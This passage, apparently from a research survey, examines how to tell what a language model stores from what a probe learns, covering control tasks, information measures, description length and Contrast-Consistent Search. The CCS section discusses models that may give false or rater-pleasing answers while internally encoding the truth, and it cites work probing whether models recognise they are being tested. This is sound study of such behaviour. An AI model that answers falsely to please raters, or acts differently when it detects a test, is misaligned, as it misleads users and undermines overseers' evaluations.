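The argument for stored knowledge also depends on attributing whatever the tuned encoder returns to the original model. In most probing work this causes little trouble, because researchers freeze the model and train only a small classifier on its vectors. But contrastive tuning changes the model itself. BioBERT has about 110 million weights, and the 200 tuning steps can adjust nearly all of them before the test begins.

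### One score, two descriptions

Let θ₀ stand for BioBERT's original weights, Δ for the changes that tuning makes to them, and g for the readout, which ranks candidates by cosine similarity. The test measures g applied to an encoder with weights θ₀ + Δ. There are two places to draw the line between model and probe:

| Description | Model | Probe | Trained numbers in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model, simple readout | θ₀ + Δ | g | none |
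| Original model, large probe | θ₀ | Δ and g | about 110 million |

Both descriptions fit BioBERT's 15.46 percent because the computation is the same, but they support different conclusions. If the model is θ₀ + Δ, the probe cannot have learned any answers, since cosine similarity has no weights to train. But then the score measures the tuned encoder, and it is not evidence about the original unless someone shows that Δ did not create the links between drugs and diseases. If the model is θ₀, the score does concern the original BioBERT, but the probe is as large as the model and may have produced the answers itself. Meng and colleagues' conclusion requires both the simple probe from the first description and the original model from the second.

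A probe with 110 million weights could easily store the answers. Its weights usually take up 440 megabytes, while one answer to each of MedLAMA's 19,000 queries would fit in 50 kilobytes, since picking one entity out of a million takes about 20 bits. But capacity alone is little evidence that the probe does store the answers, because it can contain only what its training put there.

### Random labels as a control

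The same worry arose earlier in research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using its ELMo vector. Such a probe might do well because the vectors encode grammar, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns.

A control task helps separate what the model encodes from what the probe learns. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

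| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe lets it label one more word in 1,000 correctly when the labels are real, and 216 more when they are random. Success by a probe that can learn almost any labelling is weaker evidence that the vectors encode the real one. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

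Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best probe for a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. The table returns the label a word had in the training text and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5 percent of the test words are new and the most common label fits 15 percent of words, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or 95.75 percent. Selectivity thus penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language. The objection is even stronger for facts, since nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from general rules. The important question is whether the memorising took place in pre-training or in the probe.

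Random labels may also be learnable for reasons unrelated to the probe's size. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a trained prefix, a series of 200 vectors placed before the sentence to steer the model toward naming the right label. They repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights.

| Probe | GPT-2, real labels | GPT-2, random labels | Random weights, real labels | Random weights, random labels |
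|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones lowered accuracy on the control task by 13 to 67 points, so the probe alone does not account for learning the random labels. A likely reason for the drop is that trained vectors make it easier to tell words apart. The two controls also rank the probes in opposite orders. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, but on random weights it hardly beats always guessing the most common label, which scores 12.58 percent.

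Like contrastive tuning, the prefix acts inside the network. Li and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind depend more on what the model already encodes than an external classifier does, so they fail when the weights are random. If that also holds for Contrastive-Probe, an encoder with random weights would score poorly on MedLAMA even after tuning. The trained encoder's score would then come from pre-training, though not necessarily from stored facts.

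The original control task would be too easy for Contrastive-Probe. The tuning uses no answers, so the score against a random answer key would fall to about chance. Shuffling the correct answers among the queries of each relation would be more informative, because it keeps the same types of answer and the same common answers. Any score above chance would then come from the template and frequent answers, not from the link between a particular drug and its disease.

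### Mutual information

Another approach is to measure how much information about the answer a vector contains, whatever the probe. Pimentel and colleagues use mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when the vector R is known. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimates H(T) at 3.61 bits for English parts of speech. The estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, so BERT's contained 0.16 bits more information about the label. A weak probe underestimates this information, so the paper recommends always using the most accurate one. It calls the choice between a probe extracting structure and learning the task a "false dichotomy".

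The trouble is that processing a text cannot add information about the label. For a sentence S,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

BERT practically never gives two sentences the same vectors, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

For facts, the raw text may already determine the answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a mathematical problem with a single answer leaves no uncertainty about that answer in this sense, however hard the problem is to solve. Likewise, "Entecavir may prevent ____" has a fixed set of correct answers. The written query would contain full information about those answers, and so would its vector from BioBERT before tuning, BioBERT after tuning or an encoder with random weights, as long as each encoder gives different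 queries different vectors.

In six of eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT's vectors contain slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText's, which their theory rules out. They attribute the result to probes trained on limited data and conclude that researchers should define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose such a definition. They choose a family V of permitted readouts and ask how well the best of them predicts the answer:

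H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that readout f gives to the correct answer y after receiving x, and E is the average over cases. H_V(Y) is the same minimum for readouts that receive nothing. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same total information, but a readout that cannot decrypt the message can use only the plain text.

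Suppose there are 1,024 equally common candidates, so the uncertainty without a query is 10 bits. V contains only readouts that convert cosine similarities into probabilities. With the untuned encoder, the best of these readouts gives every correct answer a probability of 1/512, which leaves 9 bits of uncertainty. With the tuned encoder, the probability is 1/64, which leaves 6 bits. Usable information rises from 1 bit to 4, though total information does not change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

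Suppose V also contains readouts large enough to recover the query from its vector and run the tuned encoder on it. The tuning is then part of the readout, so the untuned encoder also has at least 4 bits. But readouts of that size can also store all the answers. Such a readout would extract the full 10 bits from the untuned encoder, or from an encoder with random weights.

Usable information therefore works well if we treat the tuned encoder as a changed model, but the result then applies only to that model. If we treat the tuning as a probe, nearly every encoder appears to contain any knowledge we test for. The definition limits which functions count as readouts but not how training finds them. To limit the training too, one can restrict its procedure and budget, as Mao and colleagues do in defining reachability, or count the bits needed to describe the probe.

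### Description length

*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers must trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either one is easy to optimize alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the two in a single number, the length of a message. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and any probe she uses to compress them counts toward the message's length.

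In their variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that need less precision, and then whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next one:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives the labels in the next block. With 40 labels and four possible values, the first 10 labels take 2 bits each, or 20 in total. If the probe then gives each of the next 10 correct labels a probability of 0.5, they take 10 bits, and if it gives each of the last 20 a probability of 0.9, they take about 3. The message is about 33 bits long instead of 80, and it would be shorter if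 the probe learned the pattern sooner.

A probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted random part-of-speech labels more accurately (96.3 percent) than real ones (93.7 percent), but the description length under the variational code was 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was never shorter for them.

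This method makes Contrastive-Probe's large probe look much less suspicious. Suppose Alice and Bob both have BioBERT and PubMed, and Alice wants to send Bob the MedLAMA answers. Sending all the changes in Δ could take far more bits than sending the answers, but she can send the tuning recipe instead. Bob can then draw his own 10,000 sentences and tune his own copy, since ten random samples gave similar scores. The tuning program is short, and choosing among the 1,440 possible settings takes less than 11 bits, so the message is too small to contain thousands of medical answers.

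This does not cover facts in the sentences Bob draws, though few of them should match the test. A short message also does not distinguish facts from shortcuts, because a rule like "prefer names that resemble the query" is short too.

### Conditional probing

Another way to assess the tuning is to measure what it adds to a baseline, but subtracting the baseline's score can mislead. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech in 90 of 100 cases, and a model's vectors encode it only in the other 10. Subtraction gives 10 − 90 = −80, even though the vectors supply the 10 cases the baseline misses.

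Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline and the vectors together, and another on the baseline alone. In the example these score 100 and 90, so the vectors add 10. In terms of usable information, for a baseline B and vectors R,

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The difference between the layers halves because the second layer had lost information that the word vectors already supplied.

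This method would show what tuning made usable if the baseline were the encoder's untuned vectors, and what tuning made harder to use if the baseline were the tuned vectors. The second comparison could help explain why Bio-LM scored lower on BioLAMA after tuning. A baseline built from spelling and common answers would help separate stored facts from shortcuts. But all these versions require training readouts on known facts, so they would need the same checks against learned regularities as tuned prompts do.

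### Three thought experiments

A model's weights could contain the MedLAMA facts in encrypted form, with the key stored in the probe. The model alone would answer at chance level, while the probe would use the key to answer every question correctly. Pre-training would have left a trace of every fact, but a readout without the key could use none of them. If the key were 256 bits long, then by description length almost all the knowledge would be in the model, since 256 bits unlock about 380,000 bits of answers. But if the key were a random string as long as the facts themselves, neither the encrypted text nor the key would reveal anything on its own, and sending the key would take as many bits as sending the answers. It would then no longer make sense to ask which of the two holds the facts.

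A probe could contain its own medical encyclopedia, recover the query from the model's vector and look up the answer. It would score perfectly even if the model's weights were random. The model gets no credit under description length, because Alice would have to send the encyclopedia. If further training wrote the encyclopedia into the model's weights, the changed model would have that knowledge, but the original still would not.

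Suppose a library has all the right books but a scrambled catalogue. A clerk who has read none of the books sorts the cards by a simple rule, and readers start finding answers. The books are the facts in the weights, the catalogue is the arrangement of the vectors, and the readers are a readout that uses cosine similarity.

| | Encrypted facts, short key | Encyclopedia in the probe | Repaired catalogue |
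|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the facts in the original | yes | no | yes |
| Full mutual information between query and answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Usable by a simple readout | no | no | only after the repair |
| Short description, given the original | yes | no | yes |
| Original uses the facts by itself | no | no | only if it has another way to find them |

Mutual information does not distinguish between the three cases. The experiments with random letters and digits suggest that contrastive tuning is closest to the repaired catalogue, at least for word similarity.

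The library example also shows how the premise could fail. If no book mentions both entecavir and hepatitis B, the clerk's rule may still put their cards side by side, because the books about them use similar words. This link would improve the tuned encoder's scores on both usable information and description length, even though the library never contained the fact. Researchers can detect such a case only if they know what the model learned in training, so some of them plant the facts themselves.

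### What fine-tuning does to probe results

With ordinary fine-tuning, too, it can be unclear whether a gain comes from the model or the probe. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tuned three encoders to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the tuning added, averaged over the upper layers, when the probe received the start token's vector or the average of all token vectors.

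| Encoder | Start token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.73 | 1.45 |
| RoBERTa | 5.35 | 1.74 |
| ALBERT | 3.39 | 0.66 |

Much of the information about word order was already in the untuned encoders, in tokens that the probe did not receive. When the probe reads only the start token, tuning seems to have taught the encoders about word order, but at least two-thirds of the gain disappears when the probe reads averaged vectors instead. Fine-tuning also rarely did better than averaging the vectors of the untuned model.

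Contrastive-Probe also takes its vectors from the start token, so some of its gain could have the same cause. The missing test of untuned BioBERT with cosine similarity should therefore include averaged vectors. A good score would be better evidence of stored knowledge than any result after tuning, because the model would be unchanged.

Tuning can also lower probe scores. After training on the sentiment of film reviews, RoBERTa's score on the word-order test fell by 7.22 points when the probe used the start token and by 4.87 when it used averaged vectors. Mosbach and colleagues warn against interpreting a rise or fall in these scores as knowledge gained or lost.

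### Decoding and use

A probe may also decode a property that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that required a property, such as verb tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

To test for use, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the vectors and measures how the model's predictions change. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w, the vector h becomes

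h′ = h − ((h · w) / |w|²) w

Deleting the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which has no component along w. In practice, researchers repeatedly fit a new probe and delete its direction, because other directions may encode the same property. The results on BERT showed that a property can be easy to decode but have little effect on word prediction.

The deletion test is more convincing when the output changes than when it doesn't. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a model may have redundant copies of the information, and that deletion may be incomplete or may damage other concepts. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and testing these by intervening in the model, for example by copying the relevant part of a vector from one input to another and checking whether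 the output changes accordingly.

For Contrastive-Probe, whether the model uses a link between a drug and a disease again depends on whether "the model" means the tuned encoder or the original BioBERT. The tuned encoder ranks candidates by similarity, so it uses any link that affects the ranking. The original BioBERT was built to fill blanks. To show that it uses the link, researchers would have to find the link in the untuned vectors, delete it, and check whether "hepatitis" becomes less likely to fill the blank after "Entecavir may prevent". Without such a test, a high score after tuning can support a claim about what the original model stored, but not about what it uses.

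### The prompt as part of the probe

Even when the weights stay fixed, changing the prompt can change what a probe appears to find. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies probes that separate true statements from false ones along a direction in a model's vectors. Adding an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct made the direction for factual statements almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Probes trained without the instruction did not transfer reliably to prompts that included it. Different wordings of the instruction, though, gave directions closely aligned with one another.

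In another setting, changing only the prompt wording was enough to change a probe's direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method for measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested. The method subtracts a model's average vector on prompts that suggest ordinary use from its average vector on prompts that announce a test, then scores how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël paired each of six test wordings with each of six ordinary-use wordings, making 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical.

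Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the wording of the ordinary prompt changed and the test prompt stayed the same. Four models is a small sample, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. More test items would hardly have helped, because the models' ranking changed with the wording.

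MedLAMA has one template for each relation, so the standard deviations Meng and colleagues report do not measure how scores vary with the template's wording. On LAMA, changing a single word could affect BERT's scores considerably. PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT is worth checking under several wordings of each relation before anyone treats it as a difference in stored knowledge.

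## Searching for truth with contrast pairs

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is the best-known attempt to read out what a model knows without using correct answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so there is no need to ask whether tuning created what the probe finds. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to answer yes-or-no questions correctly even when the model's own answers are false.

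Training can reward a model for producing false text. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters can't spot. But information about what is true helps with many tasks, so the model's internal vectors may still encode that information.

### Contrast pairs and normalisation

A contrast pair is two versions of a statement that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS runs the model on both versions and takes a vector from each, usually at the last token. Only one version in each pair is true, and CCS looks for a direction in the vector space that separates the true versions from the false ones.

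The last word is a more obvious difference between them. A direction that only detected "Yes" would separate every pair perfectly, and would answer every question with "Yes". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract a separate average from each kind of text:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are the vectors for the "Yes" and "No" versions, μ⁺ is the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and μ⁻ is the average of all the "No" vectors.

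### The two terms of the loss

A small probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues interpret as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

The direction θ has one entry for each entry of the vector, b is a single number, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and b. For each pair, it tries to reduce

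L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. For the question about cats, four possible assignments give these losses:

| Assignment | p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
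| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence term penalises a probe that assigns both answers a probability near 0.5, and the consistency term penalises one that assigns both a probability near 0, but neither term penalises a probe that assigns high probability to the wrong answer and low probability to the right one.

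After training, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. Because the loss is the same when every answer is reversed, Burns and colleagues tried both readings of the direction on each test set and reported the more accurate one. This uses the correct answers, but only to choose between the two readings. They also outline a way to make this choice without labels, using statements joined with "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

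### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying topics, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. Both answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The researchers compared CCS with zero-shot answering, in which the model gets a question without any solved examples and the more probable answer is taken as its response. Models often lean towards one answer, so they calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until both answers came up equally often. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained on the correct answers, which they treat as a ceiling.

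| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. CCS gained 4 points on average, but almost two-thirds of that came from T5. Without T5, the average gain would be just under 2 points. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

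A direction trained on one dataset usually worked on the others. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8 percent, so the direction can't just reflect which label is usually correct in one dataset.

To test whether CCS works when a model's answers are unreliable, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent on the same prompts. The model's vectors seem to still encode the right answers even when it gives wrong ones.

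A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, which weakens the evidence. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. CCS's robustness also depended on using vectors from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With vectors from its decoder, which produces the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent. Models trained to give false answers allow a stricter test.

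### How CCS differs from contrastive tuning

The two methods have similar names, but they train different things and answer different questions.

| | CCS | Contrastive-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | A direction and one extra number | Nearly all of the encoder's weights |
| What "contrast" means | Two opposite answers to one question | The right ending of a sentence against other texts in the batch |
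| What the readout does | Judges whether a given answer is true | Finds an entity in a long list |
| Score from guessing | 50 percent | Close to 0 |

To answer "Entecavir may prevent ____", CCS would need a separate yes-or-no question for every disease on the list.

CCS makes the third premise of the argument for stored knowledge much easier to defend, because its vectors come from the original model. The direction it finds has at most a few thousand entries, and CCS uses correct answers only to choose the direction's sign at the end. But a direction that gives correct answers may represent something other than truth. Most of the ten datasets also supply the text that the answer depends on, such as a film review, so they measure how well a model's vectors capture the content of that text more than whether the model has stored a fact.

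### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every possible yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h(q) be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

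Suppose the feature is whether the question contains a digit:

| Question | h | p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

This probe gets two of the three questions wrong, but its loss is zero, the lowest value possible. The same substitution proves that the loss is zero for any h, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

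In a second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues prove that we can change any probe's answers to any pattern we like without changing its loss. We reverse its answer to a chosen question by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The proof uses a corrected loss that rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a single direction can express them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe is much less flexible than an arbitrary function, although it can fit almost any division of the training questions if the vectors have more entries than there are training texts. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to track truth, and what CCS finds depends on which features training favours.

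### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two methods that don't explicitly use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired vectors vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

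In the first experiment, half the film review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the added word "Banana" and the others with "Shed". All three methods fell to about 50 percent accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment. PCA and k-means instead separated banana prompts from shed prompts, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy.

At first sight this shouldn't happen, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. In a discussion of the commentary that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published with the paper, the explanation is that models also encode combinations of features. Suppose one direction encodes the combination of the label and the added word as follows:

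| Added word | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The average is 0 over all texts labelled "positive" and over all texts labelled "negative", so normalisation subtracts nothing. The two texts in each pair have opposite values, so the direction satisfies the CCS loss, and it sorts the questions into banana and shed. Truth has the same form in this dataset, since a text is true if its label matches the sentiment of the review, so the loss can't distinguish the two kinds of match.

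Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the second experiment used a stated opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is" and the label. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately, and their predictions depended little on the review. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

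As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt also makes agreement with Alice the natural way to continue the text, so following her isn't clearly a mistake. The experiment with random words avoids this second objection.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but didn't state her view on the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

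Probes trained on the correct answers still worked well throughout these experiments. The vectors contained the information about the reviews, but another feature was more prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues propose using such changes to the prompt as sanity checks. Researchers would insert a feature unrelated to knowledge and measure how well the probe predicts both that feature and the truth. In their commentary, they add the harder requirement of showing that a probe has found the model's own knowledge and not that of a character the model is simulating.

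Burns has responded to such worries by arguing that only a few features will closely resemble truth, so researchers could check them all. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what many different people and groups believe. Their evidence is incomplete, because when they tried to make CCS recover the mistaken beliefs of political groups, they got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. In a poll among themselves, they gave a 70 percent chance that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't directly help to make AI systems safe.

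### How much the loss contributes

If the loss doesn't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often gives correct answers. Emmons (2023) argues in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the explanation is the contrast pairs. PCA on the differences within pairs reaches 97 percent of the accuracy of CCS, and a related method that looks for two clusters reaches 98 percent. These ratios slightly overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because guessing already scores 50 percent. PCA's improvement over guessing is about nine-tenths of CCS's.

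PCA is also less different from CCS than it seems. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when texts lie far from the middle, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the two texts of a pair lie on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore rewards both properties. Its success shows that the particular loss of CCS adds little, but not that consistency is irrelevant.

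Even random directions do surprisingly well on contrast pairs. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, averaged several methods over five datasets, with vectors from three models:

| Method | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 63.9 |
| CCS | 71.1 |
| PCA | 73.1 |
| New loss, with one setting chosen by labels | 75.6 |
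| Probe trained with labels | 86.7 |

The accuracies of a direction and its reverse add up to 100 percent, so random directions would average 50 percent if nobody picked the better of the two. Picking the better one raises the average to 63.9 percent, and CCS adds only 7.2 points to that. Pairing two nearly identical texts already removes most differences other than the one between the answers.

Fry and colleagues also warn against treating the outputs of CCS as probabilities. On one dataset, CCS gave much more confident outputs with vectors from UnifiedQA's encoder than with those from the decoder, but its accuracy was 52.3 percent with the encoder and 97.8 percent with the decoder.

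Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, switched off each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy averaged about 96 percent with both terms, 94 percent with the confidence term alone, and 65 percent with the consistency term alone. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the vectors vary a lot. Consistency by itself is easy to achieve along a direction where the vectors don't vary, because every text then gets a probability near 0.5.

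They also found a case where CCS picked up a prominent feature instead of truth, even though no one had planted that feature. COPA is a dataset of questions about cause and effect. In one example, a host served dinner to his guests, and the two options for what happened next are that the guests went hungry and that they were gracious. On COPA, CCS averaged 59 percent with Llama 2, and its result depended heavily on the random starting point.

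Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. The top direction for COPA tracked whether the chosen option was the more unpleasant one, and the second predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy. Two directions stood out for COPA and only one for the Amazon reviews, so the strengths give some warning, without labels, that the top direction may not be the one that predicts the right answer. But telling which direction is which takes labels or a person reading examples.

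Balanced data may also have helped CCS. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the original experiments all used equal numbers of each answer, and that CCS performs worse without this balance. Researchers can't easily balance the data if they don't know the answers.

### Repairs

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove prominent distractions before training the probe. They average the two vectors of each pair, group the pairs by these averages, and normalise each group separately. If the groups correspond to banana and shed, the "positive" texts in the banana group average +1 in the table of combinations above, and subtracting this average leaves 0, which removes the misleading direction.

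The table shows accuracy in percent on film reviews with the model Mistral-7B.

| Prompt and method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words, PCA | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 68 | 69 |

Probes trained with labels scored 94 percent with the random words and 85 percent with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalisation closes much of the gap between CCS and labelled probes. Laurito and colleagues also found opinions less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. On three models, they couldn't reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice, and CCS remained accurate without any correction.

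Cluster normalisation requires the average of a pair to contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues write that this seems to hold in practice. It can't hold strictly for film reviews, because both texts contain the same review and their average should carry some trace of its sentiment. If the groups divided positive reviews from negative ones, the normalisation would remove the answer. The method therefore still depends on which feature is most prominent, though now in the averages.

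Cluster normalisation also does not remove the effect of prompt wording. Farquhar and colleagues had found that unsupervised probes did better on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. Laurito and colleagues saw the same pattern on a dataset of true and false claims, where CCS scored 66 percent with a plain prompt and 76 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 65 and 76 percent.

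Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a further consistency test instead of changing what the probe finds. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one, often by adding "not", and attach "Yes" and "No" to each. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

CI = p(x⁺) p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻) p(x̄⁻)

where x is the safe statement and x̄ the harmful one. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is 0.77. A probe that accepts one statement and rejects the other gets a value near 0.

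Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with "not" and with a control that replaced it with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this replacement changed the index by 0.32 on average, while rephrasing the opposition changed it by only 0.07. Because "ttt" is as easy to detect as "not", the probes must respond to what negation does to a sentence.

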